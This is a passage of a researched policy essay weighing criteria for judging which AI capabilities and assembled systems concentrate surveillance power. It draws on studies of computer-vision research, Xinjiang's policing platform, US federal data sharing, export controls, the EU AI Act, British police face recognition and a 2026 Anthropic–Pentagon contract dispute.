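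The saving in staff often comes from a combination of skills, which makes it unclear how much to attribute to any one of them. In the city example, transcription alone cuts the staff by 40%, while transcription and a good filter together cut it by 96% or more. A text filter alone saves nothing, because it can't search audio. A funder could count the whole saving against every skill that contributes to it, but would then also have to mark text search, which libraries and courts rely on.

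The larger difficulty is that people want most software that hears or sees because it replaces labour. Captioning software lets a university caption every lecture without hiring typists, and a screening model lets a few radiologists check many scans. Counting only labour that goes into watching people would not exempt the skills behind these uses, because the model that replaces the typist can also replace the wiretapper. The criterion would catch population-wide surveillance, but it would be far too broad.

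### How much of computer vision is surveillance?

Research on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, gives some idea of how much a judgement about skills might cover. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) linked more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference, published between 1990 and 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025, and Nature Asia's press release (2025) gives the same main figures.

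The researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents, and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data relating to humans. Across the larger collection, the number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

Both results depend on how the researchers coded the documents. In the hand-read sample, "data relating to humans" covered bodies and body parts, but also "human spaces" such as homes, offices and roads, and traces of people's preferences or social lives. One paper counted under human spaces divides a scene into objects, using a picture of an office as its example. Bodies and body parts alone account for 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents.

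For the larger collection, the researchers used a list of 57 words. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if its text contained any of them, and counted a paper if at least one such patent cited it. The list includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "street", "pedestrian" and "recommend", so a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians would count. Kalluri and colleagues checked each word against ten patents and dropped the unreliable ones, such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. But their test was whether a word indicated data about people or their surroundings, which is much looser than whether anyone meant to monitor those people.

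The fivefold rise is also the product of two trends. The number of computer-vision papers cited by any patent grew about 3.5 times, from 664 to 2,327, and the share of those papers cited in surveillance patents grew about 1.6 times, from 50% to 79%. Most of the rise therefore reflects the first trend. The increase in the share is still substantial, though it may partly reflect longer patents or more citations per paper, since either would give a paper more chances to meet the test.

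Kalluri and colleagues see the results as an indictment of the whole field. They define surveillance broadly, as gathering or attending to data that someone can connect to other people, and they argue that the possibility of being monitored can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. Because they rely on the uses that researchers and inventors themselves describe, they don't think a few bad actors misusing innocent work can explain the pattern. They also looked for papers and patents that guaranteed people control over their own data, and found none. Abeba Birhane, a co-author, told Trinity College Dublin that they had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance", not a small harmful portion of the research.

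They also found that papers often call people "objects". One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but the tiny labels in its first figure include "person" and "person sitting". This is a good reason not to rely on researchers' descriptions of their own work, and it would affect any criterion that a funder applied by reading grant proposals.

A critic could take the same figures as proof that this view is too broad. Only 1% of the papers in the hand-read sample dealt exclusively with non-human data. Differential development requires a funder to know what to slow down first, and the view gives almost no guidance on that if it makes nearly all the other papers suspect. The study is strong evidence that computer vision is largely about people and the places they live in, but much weaker evidence that most of the field helps anyone monitor a population.

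A narrower definition gives a much lower figure. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, counted papers on six tasks: face recognition, following a person between cameras, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool face recognition. These made up 5.5% of about 260,000 computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019, and the share stayed fairly stable. The two studies cover different collections of papers, but their different definitions probably explain most of the gap between 5.5% and 90%.

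Acharya and colleagues call their count conservative because it leaves out general techniques such as removing noise from images, which improves wedding photographs as well as surveillance footage. A supporter of the labour-replacement criterion would object to that omission, because software may need a clearer image to replace a human viewer. Yet even the short list includes tasks with obvious protective uses. Detecting fake faces, for example, can stop a thief from getting into someone's bank account, though it can also expose a journalist in disguise.

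### The marginal-benefit criterion

A more selective version of this view, the marginal-benefit criterion, applies to the next improvement in a capability rather than to everything the capability can do. It flags an improvement if the main added value is in watching people who have not agreed to be watched. It could therefore flag one improvement in face recognition but not another.

Long-range gait recognition would probably be marked. A clinic can ask a patient to walk past a camera a few metres away, and a bank can ask a customer to show a card. The people with most to gain from recognising a walk at several hundred metres are those who can't ask for cooperation, or don't want to. Some uses are exceptions, such as searching for a missing person with dementia, but they seem few compared with uses in policing and military surveillance.

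Better captions would normally pass the power-concentration criterion. Suppose a model's word error rate falls from 10% to 5%. This would help a deaf viewer far more than an agency searching calls for a name. At 150 words a minute, the viewer would see seven or eight errors a minute instead of 15, which makes a programme noticeably easier to follow. Suppose the name comes up three times in a conversation. If errors are independent and names are no harder than other words, the agency's chance of finding at least one mention rises from 99.9% to 99.99%. Even if the model gets names wrong four times as often as other words, that chance rises only from about 94% to 99%.

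This criterion would also narrow Acharya and colleagues' list considerably. Following a person between cameras is the most likely of the six tasks to be marked, since people rarely ask for it. The number of papers on this task grew from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, though that was still less than 1% of computer-vision papers. Researchers at Chinese institutions produced 56% of the work on it over the same period, so a decision by American or European funders to slow it would not have affected most of it.

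The criterion has two weaknesses that are hard to fix. Someone has to estimate the value of an improvement before it exists, and the estimate depends on whose benefits count and for how much. Software that separates overlapping voices would help both an eavesdropper in a restaurant and a hearing-aid user at the next table. There are probably many more hearing-aid users than eavesdroppers, but one eavesdropper may do much more harm than one user gains in benefit. The criterion provides no way to weigh that harm against the benefits.

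The criterion's other weakness is that it doesn't account for cumulative effects. Each improvement in transcription, translation and search could pass because it mainly benefits ordinary users, even if together the improvements make it possible to monitor a city with a few dozen staff.

### Speech recognition for minority languages

The caption example starts from a model that is already good. For many minority languages, models are much worse, so an improvement can give both speakers and those who monitor them a capability they didn't have before.

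Human Rights Watch's *China Voice Biometric Collection Threatens Privacy* (2017) reports that Chinese police were building a national database of voice patterns. Police in Anhui province had collected 70,000 voice patterns by 2015. Police in Xinjiang, home to 11 million Uyghurs, bought collection systems in 2016. The database links each voice to an identity number, and through it to records such as the person's ethnicity, home address and hotel stays. iFlytek, a speech-technology company, supplied the police in both regions and said it could develop systems for minority languages, including Tibetan and Uyghur.

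Most of this evidence concerns recognising who is speaking, which doesn't require software that understands the language. iFlytek's statement about Tibetan and Uyghur is a claim about what the company could build, and the report doesn't document police using automatic transcripts of either language. An unnamed expert told Human Rights Watch that a system could listen for one voice on at most 50 telephone lines at a time. That limit is probably out of date. One processor can now keep up with about 525 lines when transcribing speech, although tracing a voice is a different task.

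Without speech recognition, monitoring a minority language is especially hard to staff. At ten minutes of speech per person per day, a community of 50,000 people would need about 1,040 listeners. Unless the government taught outsiders the language, one in 48 members of the community would have to do this work, compared with the roughly one in 55 East Germans who were Stasi employees or informers. Many listeners would hear relatives and neighbours, and would have good reason to leave things out or warn someone. Software would remove this obstacle, so the labour-replacement criterion counts most heavily against speech recognition in the languages that have the fewest tools.

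Speakers of these languages also have the most to gain. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in 2025, covers about 500 languages that previously had no speech recognition. It could give their speakers their first captions, dictation software and searchable recordings of their grandparents. Delaying the release would have left them without tools that English speakers have had for years.

The result of applying the marginal-benefit criterion to such a release depends on the language and the government involved. For a language such as Welsh, whose speakers live in a democracy, nearly all of the added benefit would go to the speakers. For Uyghur, it depends on what the Chinese police already have. If iFlytek has built the system it said it could, a public model helps the police little and Uyghur speakers a good deal, at least those living abroad. The danger may be greater from a government with a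 restive minority and no speech-technology industry of its own, because it could download a model it couldn't have built. But a developer that publishes its models can't release them to Welsh speakers and the Uyghur diaspora while withholding them from that government.

A developer could train a transcription model on stories and broadcasts that speakers have agreed to share, and leave out recordings that resemble tapped telephone calls. The model would probably then perform worse on intercepted speech. But a ministry that already taps telephones has plenty of recordings, and it could adapt the model on its own by paying someone to transcribe just a few hours of them.

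## The view that the assembled system is what should be marked

If a ministry can adapt almost any speech model with a few hours of recordings, judging models one at a time is unlikely to stop it. Another view is that the criterion should apply to the systems people build from these skills, rather than to the skills themselves. On this view, a camera, a transcription model and a population register are each fairly harmless. The power comes from combining them so that someone can identify people who never took part, cover a whole population, keep the results, and link them across different areas of life.

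Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, support this view by comparing six systems, including police face-recognition vans in Britain and a face-payment system in the Moscow metro. They found that the most important features were wide data integration and the use of civil records for policing. They conclude that a system doesn't need highly capable models to help a government rule in an authoritarian way. But they chose only systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and left mitigating features for later work. Their comparison therefore can't show how often integrated records do no such harm, as in Denmark, which has linked its residents' health records for decades and remains a democracy.

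### Why combined records reveal more

Suppose an agency in a city of one million wants to know who owns a phone. The phone is near a certain clinic on Tuesdays, at a certain mosque on Fridays and in a certain district every night. If 2% of residents are near the clinic on Tuesdays, 1% go to the mosque and 0.5% live in the district, and these are independent, the number of residents who fit all three is

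1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 1.

People often pray near where they live, so in practice a few more people would match all three facts. Still, combining three facts that each apply to thousands of people is nearly enough to identify one person.

Combining records also produces facts that none of them contains alone. A vehicle register lists the owner of each car, and a checkpoint log lists who drove past. Only someone with both can see that a man is driving a car that belongs to somebody else. An agency that keeps the records can also look back at people who didn't interest it at the time. If a strike leader becomes prominent in March, the agency can look up everyone she met in the previous two years.

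### The mosaic argument in US law

American lawyers call a version of this idea the mosaic theory. Federal agencies were the first to use it, when they refused to release documents that looked trivial because a foreign intelligence service might piece them together. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985).

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court used this argument to rule against the police, who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days without a valid warrant. The court reasoned that a stranger might see any one of the car's trips, but nobody would see all of them. Together, the trips could show whether the driver went to church every week, drank heavily or was having medical treatment. The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), though the majority did so because officers had physically attached the tracker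 to the car.

The Supreme Court came closer to the mosaic argument in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that police generally need a warrant to obtain seven days or more of a phone's location history. The records in that case covered 127 days and contained 12,898 locations. The Court took the seven-day figure from one of the requests in the case and didn't decide whether a shorter period would also require a warrant. The legal scholar Orin Kerr warned in 2012 that courts would struggle to say how long police must watch someone, or which methods they must combine, before the pieces form a mosaic.

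In 2021 another federal appeals court applied *Carpenter* to planes that filmed about 90% of Baltimore in daylight. Each person appeared only as a dot, but police could follow a dot to a house or a street camera and work out who it was. The court held that using this footage without a warrant was unconstitutional, even though no single image identified anyone.

These cases are about how police obtain information, so they offer much less guidance on joining records that different agencies already hold lawfully. A closer case is *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), in which the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a compiled criminal record from journalists. Many of the entries were public in some courthouse or police station, but the Court considered the compilation a greater intrusion than the scattered entries. That decision concerned disclosure to outsiders. Sharing between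 agencies falls mainly under the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally requires a person's consent but has broad exceptions.

### The identification-and-linkage criterion

The view leads to an identification-and-linkage criterion, under which a system increases risk if it identifies people across a population without their participation and links the results to lasting records. Captioning software and cancer screening pass easily because they don't identify anyone. A passport gate that deletes its photographs also passes. A camera network fails if it searches every face against a national register and stores each sighting under an identity number.

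Whether a system attaches a name or number to a person is close to a yes-or-no matter, although any particular match may be wrong. The other conditions are matters of degree:

- Coverage can range from one railway station to a whole country.
- Storage can last an hour or a lifetime.
- The system may join two datasets or fifty.
- Participation can be more or less free. Someone who has to show an identity card to enter a market takes part in the check, but only because the alternative is to go without food.

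A regulator could set thresholds, such as covering half the residents of a district and storing records for 90 days. These would be as arbitrary as the seven days in *Carpenter*, and an operator could avoid the storage threshold by deleting its records on day 89. But operators would at least know what the thresholds were, as drivers know speed limits, which are also arbitrary. A threshold for participation would be harder to set, since almost everyone has to deal with hospitals, banks and tax offices.

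### The Xinjiang platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a policing system in Xinjiang, a region of western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, is based on a copy of the phone app that officials use to work with the system. Cure53, a German security company, reverse engineered the app to find what data it requests and what instructions it gives. Human Rights Watch combined the results with its earlier research on government procurement documents.

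| Part | What it does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Street cameras, some with face recognition | Supply sightings | Procurement documents |
| Wi-Fi sniffers | Collect the unique addresses of phones and computers | Procurement documents |
| Checkpoints and visitor registers | Supply records of who passes; some checkpoints receive warnings about people to stop | Procurement documents |
| Parcel records | Apparently supply details of deliveries | App code |
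| Officials' phones | Collect details such as height, blood type, bank account and relatives | App screens and code |
| Flagging rules | Send officers to investigate people | App screens and code |

The platform links this information to each person's national identity number. Its rules appear to be simple. For example, officers should investigate if a driver isn't the car's registered owner. The platform also flags people who use more electricity than normal, use a phone registered to someone else, or leave their registered area without permission. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

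Even the app's face recognition is mostly verification, a harmless-looking check of whether the photograph on an identity card matches the person's face. A criterion covering only one-to-many face searches would exclude the app, although the platform around it can track people by their cars, phones and cards.

The platform also fits poorly with the idea that surveillance becomes dangerous when it needs few people. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government bodies and state companies to visit and monitor households. If they all served at once, there would be one for every 65 Turkic Muslims, close to the Stasi's ratio of one in 55. Some officials complained of exhaustion, but the app scores their work and lets superiors check on them, and the authorities have detained officials they considered disloyal. The platform therefore concentrates power by making a large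 staff easier to control rather than by shrinking it.

The app's code is good evidence of what officials had to collect in late 2017, when the developers published that version. The central system is much less well documented, and Human Rights Watch, which never logged in, calls it largely a black box. We can only infer that the platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang, but the inference is strong because local governments told officials to cover "everyone in every household". It is unclear whether the platform connects to police systems elsewhere in China. One menu lets officers record that a missing person has left Xinjiang, which they presumably wouldn't need to do if the systems were connected.

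The Chinese government says the surveillance is needed to fight terrorism, separatism and extremism. Serious attacks had occurred, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, and the app does ask officers to look for violent videos. But many behaviours it flags, such as going out by the back door or having a relative with a new phone number, have no clear connection to violence. Human Rights Watch concludes that counter-terrorism isn't a central goal. It also reports that the authorities sent some people flagged by the platform to political education camps.

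### The merging of US federal records

The United States has no known equivalent of the Xinjiang platform. But since 2025, federal agencies have linked many records they used to keep separate, and immigration enforcement has been a main use. In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, which required agencies to give designated officials full access to unclassified records and to share data with one another. Its stated purpose is to find waste, fraud and abuse. The administration has also said the data helps it enforce immigration law and stop ineligible people from claiming benefits.

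Official documents and court filings confirm several of the main parts. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could request taxpayers' addresses for criminal investigations. ICE then asked about 1.28 million people, and the Internal Revenue Service supplied addresses for about 47,000 of them (3.7%). In November a federal judge found the sharing probably unlawful and suspended it.

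The health department gave DHS data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Associated Press reported in July 2025 that ICE would have access to the records of all 79 million enrollees. A group of states sued, and a judge barred ICE from using data from those states. In December he allowed ICE to use basic details such as addresses, but not medical records, while the case continued.

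DHS also expanded SAVE, a service that agencies had mainly used to check the status of individual immigrants. After DHS connected it to Social Security records, states could upload whole voter rolls and check millions of people at once, including citizens born in the United States. Texas checked about 18 million voters and announced in October 2025 that 2,724 might not be citizens. County officials soon found people on the list who had already proved their citizenship.

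ICE officers also have Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photograph of someone's face with government images. According to a DHS document that the technology news site 404 Media published in 2025, people can't refuse the scan, and the department keeps the photographs for 15 years.

People disagree about whether all this amounts to one system. The League of Women Voters and other plaintiffs have sued, alleging that the administration unlawfully built national databases that include citizens. The administration says its data sharing is lawful. In April 2025 ICE gave the data-analysis company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for software to help select people for deportation and track departures. The *New York Times* reported the next month that Palantir's work for several agencies could make it easier to merge their data. Palantir denied building a master list of Americans.

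The identification-and-linkage criterion doesn't depend on settling that dispute. If officers can search several large databases for the same person, it matters little whether the files sit on one server. These transfers meet most of the criterion's conditions, since they cover many millions of people and join lasting records across tax, health and voting. Whether they meet the participation condition is less clear, because people gave the information themselves, but for other purposes. The criterion also doesn't consider whether people can challenge the system in court. American judges have suspended or narrowed some of the transfers, but people in Xinjiang have no independent court to appeal to.

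A system can also be more scattered. Sania and colleagues describe the American company Flock Safety, whose number-plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities and connect to an FBI database. Businesses and residents' associations own much of the footage, and informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state restrictions. No single operator has assembled this system, so it is hard to say whom a regulator should hold responsible.

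### Export control as a test of the criterion

Export control is the closest thing to a working version of the criterion. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It defines cyber-surveillance items as those "specially designed" to watch people covertly by collecting or analysing data from computer and communication systems. Some of these items, including equipment for intercepting phone calls, are on a control list, and exporters need a licence to sell them abroad.

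Article 5 adds a catch-all clause for cyber-surveillance items that aren't on the list. The exporter needs a licence if the authorities warn that the items may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter who learns of such a purpose must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. A theoretical risk of misuse isn't enough to trigger the duty to report, according to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which the European Commission also issued as a recommendation.

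Under the guidelines, an item is specially designed for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. Face recognition doesn't automatically qualify, because people also use it to unlock devices or prove their identity. Software that can analyse stored video might qualify, but officials would have to examine what it was designed for. Cameras in public places don't qualify on their own, but a system that combines them with AI or large databases might. This is very close to the idea that the assembled system matters more than its parts.

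The word "covert" is also a problem. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, points out that many of the most worrying uses of face recognition rely on cameras that everyone can see. The guidelines partly address this, since surveillance in a public place can count as covert if the operator uses the data for purposes that people don't know about. The Moscow metro's face-payment system seems to fit. Passengers were told it was for paying fares, but Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. The system could still fall outside the definition, though, because its main purpose was to collect fares.

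In July 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a control aimed more directly at face recognition (Federal Register, 2024). It would have required licences to export systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning" to many countries, but exempted systems that only check whether someone may use a phone, a car or a building. This is roughly the line between verification and identification. But the bureau also wrote that there was no longer any effective difference between systems that need a person's permission and those that work secretly. If so, a buyer could turn an exempt product into a controlled one fairly easily.

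In 2020 the bureau had asked for views on surveillance exports. In 11 of the 22 public comments it received, the commenters preferred controls on particular users and uses to controls on listed items. Exporters warned that the items were often widely available and had many uses, so a list would be too broad and soon out of date. The bureau proposed both kinds of control. A second rule would have required a licence to send any item already on the US control list to police and other security bodies in countries under American arms embargoes and in certain other sanctioned countries.

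The item controls appear to have gone no further. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an American trade-law firm, reports that the Commerce Department's 2025 agenda listed a proposed rule on items controlled for crime-control reasons as withdrawn. The firm's summary doesn't mention face recognition, but its description of the rule fits the proposed item controls. Its summary of a later agenda lists no such rule, although a related proposal on military and intelligence users was still pending.

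There is little practical experience to learn from. The American proposal doesn't seem to have taken effect, and SIPRI reported in 2024 that use of the EU's catch-all clause had been limited, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it.

### If every part is ordinary

The main objection to the criterion is that the component dilemma returns, because a contractor can build a surveillance system from products that were not specially designed for surveillance. The Xinjiang app uses Baidu's maps, and its rules are simple enough for any competent programmer to write. SIPRI notes that the EU's control list contains only tools made specifically for police and intelligence agencies. Governments have left out genuinely dual-use products for fear of disrupting legitimate trade in cybersecurity tools.

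The catch-all clause only partly closes this gap. Under the EU guidelines, exporters should be suspicious if an item could help configure a system known for abuses. But the clause applies only to items that meet the definition of cyber-surveillance, and an ordinary database doesn't, even if the buyer is a security ministry. To apply the clause, the authorities would have to treat the database as part of a larger system, which is difficult if each supplier exports one piece.

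Defenders of the criterion can reply that assembling the parts is hard to hide. Someone has to install the cameras, win the contract, connect the databases and get permission to use them. The state-owned company behind the Xinjiang platform announced its contract at a press conference in March 2016, and procurement notices later revealed many of the system's sources. In the United States, much of the evidence comes from published orders, contracts and court records. A licensing office or parliamentary committee can examine this work without judging transcription or image recognition in general.

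This reply is convincing where an outsider has both the information and the power to act. Export controls give foreign governments some power over a country that has to buy integration work abroad, but Xinjiang's platform came from a Chinese state company. Foreign suppliers provided other equipment, such as DNA sequencers from the American company Thermo Fisher, but the platform could have joined car, phone and identity records without it. Integration may also become less visible if language models can do work that now requires a contractor.

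The records are harder to replace than the software. A contractor can download a speech model, but not a register of everyone's name, address, relatives and identity number. Governments spend years building such registers, and few other organisations have anything comparable. They are probably the closest thing surveillance has to fissile material, with the large difference that a health service needs them too. The American judge who suspended the tax disclosures had to decide only whether the tax authority could lawfully hand over the addresses, and did not have to assess any software.

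## The view that only uses and access can be judged

Some people think no judgement about surveillance should depend on the technology. On their view, nobody can classify a skill, or even an assembled system, without knowing who uses it on whom, for what purpose and under whose supervision. The judge in the tax case, for example, could have ruled the same way if the tax authority had kept its files on paper.

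Suppose a university, a police force and an interior ministry all download the same speech model. The university captions lectures, the police transcribe a suspected kidnapper's calls for 30 days under a warrant, and the ministry transcribes every call in a restive province. An engineer couldn't tell from examining the model which use threatened anyone, but a lawyer could rank the three uses without seeing the software.

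The argument also applies to whole systems. Denmark's linked health records come close to meeting the identification-and-linkage criterion, yet few people think they threaten Danish democracy. They would become much more threatening if the police could search them for evidence of drug treatment, which would require a new access rule but no new software.

### What the criterion asks

The use-and-access criterion marks a use by its operator, its targets and the checks on it, and not by the technology. "Access" extends the judgement to an earlier stage, when someone decides who may have the model, the database or the search results. In practice the criterion comes down to four questions:

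- **Operator.** Can the operator arrest, dismiss or otherwise punish the people it watches?
- **Targets.** Did the operator choose them for a stated reason, or does it watch everyone in a place?
- **Purpose.** Is the purpose narrow enough for an outsider to notice a departure from it?
- **Oversight.** Can somebody whom the operator cannot dismiss refuse permission, inspect the records and stop the use?

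The ministry does badly on all four. The police do badly only on the first, since a judge has seen the grounds for suspicion and set an end date. The university does well on all four, so captions need no special exemption.

A contractor also gains nothing by buying a surveillance system in pieces, because the criterion applies to what the customer eventually does with it. It is harder to decide how many bad answers are too many, or what to do when a narrow purpose comes with weak oversight. Courts routinely make this kind of judgement, but usually about one case at a time.

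### How the EU AI Act sorts face recognition

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies much of this reasoning to face recognition. It bans police from identifying people live and at a distance in publicly accessible places, unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
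- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding someone suspected of one of 16 listed kinds of crime, such as murder or armed robbery, where the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. The same camera and software could therefore be legal when police are looking for a kidnapped child and illegal when they are looking for shoplifters.

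Searching recorded footage is less restricted. The Act treats it as "high-risk", which brings duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Police must generally request approval before such a search or within 48 hours, though not for a first attempt to identify a suspect from evidence of a crime. They may not search footage in an untargeted way with no link to an offence. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which deliberately preserves some of the human labour that better software would remove. National law can exempt the police from this rule.

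The Act mostly exempts verification from these duties. It does not class a system as high-risk if its sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so a passport gate is exempt even if its model could also search a crowd. Because the exemption depends on purpose, a customer who changes an exempt product's purpose to a high-risk one takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. This is a reasonable answer to the recombination problem, but it works only if someone finds out about the change.

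The Act otherwise mostly regulates uses, but it also bans AI tools that build or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies to companies as well as police, regardless of who later searches the database or why. The best-known such database belongs to Clearview AI, an American company, and holds more than 30 billion photographs. The ban fits the earlier finding that records are harder to replace than software.

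The ban on scraping is narrow. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude voice samples from it, so a company could collect voices from podcasts to build a speaker-recognition gallery without breaching the ban. Data-protection law would still apply. Enforcement against foreign companies is also difficult. When the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million under data-protection law in 2024, the company called the decision unenforceable.

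An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on face scraping and most live police identification | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for other remote identification, including searches of recorded footage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

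The last row can include cancer-screening software, which the Act may class as high-risk because a mistake could harm a patient. The high-risk category therefore can't serve as a test of power concentration, since it can include both tumour detectors and camera networks. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency's search of every face in a capital could fall outside it.

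### Live face recognition by British police

Britain is outside the EU, and its police use live face recognition for a much wider range of offences. Officers park a van in a busy street, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, reported scanning more than three million faces in 203 deployments in the year to September 2025. The scans produced just over 2,000 alerts, of which the force counted 10 as false. It attributed 962 arrests to the deployments.

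About 0.5% of the London alerts were wrong, compared with more than 99% in the station example, presumably because the force uses a stricter threshold and a good algorithm. The London figures don't show how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. Eight of the 10 false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference reliably, but the imbalance is in the direction one would expect from NIST's tests.

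Whether the use is acceptable doesn't depend only on accuracy. The police scanned more than 3,000 faces for every arrest, and nearly all belonged to people nobody suspected of anything. The force says it deletes their biometric data immediately. That counts strongly in its favour on the identification-and-linkage criterion, because almost nobody's movements enter a lasting record. The judgment on the use-and-access criterion depends largely on who decides which names go on the watchlist.

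In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because its rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The court did not object to the technology itself. Forces then wrote more detailed policies and continued using it.

Police have greatly increased their use of face recognition since then. *The Guardian* and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported that police scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. The UK still had no statute devoted to police face recognition in December 2025, when the Home Office opened a consultation on creating one, along with a new oversight body. Until Parliament passes such a law, forces rely on their general powers, data-protection and human-rights law, and professional guidance.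 In January 2026, before the consultation had closed, the government announced that the number of face-recognition vans would rise from 10 to 50.

Rules that police write for themselves can also change quickly. The same two news organisations reported in December 2025 that tests of the software forces use to search custody photographs had found that it suggested wrong matches more often for women and Black people. Police chiefs raised the threshold for a match to reduce the bias, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The software stayed the same throughout, which supports the claim that use matters more than technology, but the operators were also the people setting the rule.

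### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can try to set the rule instead, as Anthropic, an American AI company, did in a 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The main facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists the undisputed ones.

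American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, since 2024. By January 2026 the department's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter a model or switch it off after delivering it.

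In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He called its concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

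#### The data that governments can buy

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which Anthropic's surveillance clause forbade, and that such surveillance was illegal. If it was illegal, "all lawful uses" already excluded it, and the clause was unnecessary.

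Anthropic's chief executive disagreed about the law in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), giving commercial data as an example. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Both the purchases and the analysis might be lawful.

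*Carpenter* left this gap open because it limited what police may demand from a phone company but didn't address what an agency may buy from a data broker. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the same department, told Congress in 2021 that it didn't think *Carpenter* required a warrant for such purchases. It also said its staff had searched the American part of its data only five times in two and a half years. That is far from mass surveillance, but the number was small because of the agency's own rules and the effort that analysis takes, and software can reduce that effort.

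The two sides could therefore both oppose "mass surveillance of Americans" and still disagree about which uses that covered. A rule about use must define the forbidden use, and a rule that defines it by reference to existing law has the same gaps as that law. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed. In early March, it said it had added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. This suggests that a contract could close the gap, at least on paper.

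Anthropic's restriction also had a large gap, because it protected only Americans. Amodei expressly supported lawful foreign intelligence work. There is some logic to distinguishing Americans from foreigners, since a ruler who monitors foreigners doesn't usually concentrate power over his own voters. But the restriction doesn't protect people who live under another country's military control.

#### The designation and the rulings

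Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and banned military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designations followed in early March under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

In August the district court in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the designation went beyond the law it relied on, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The department had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models already in use. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

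In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law is broader because it covers the risk that "any person", hostile or not, might manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, so it could use training to limit what the military does with Claude. The majority held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

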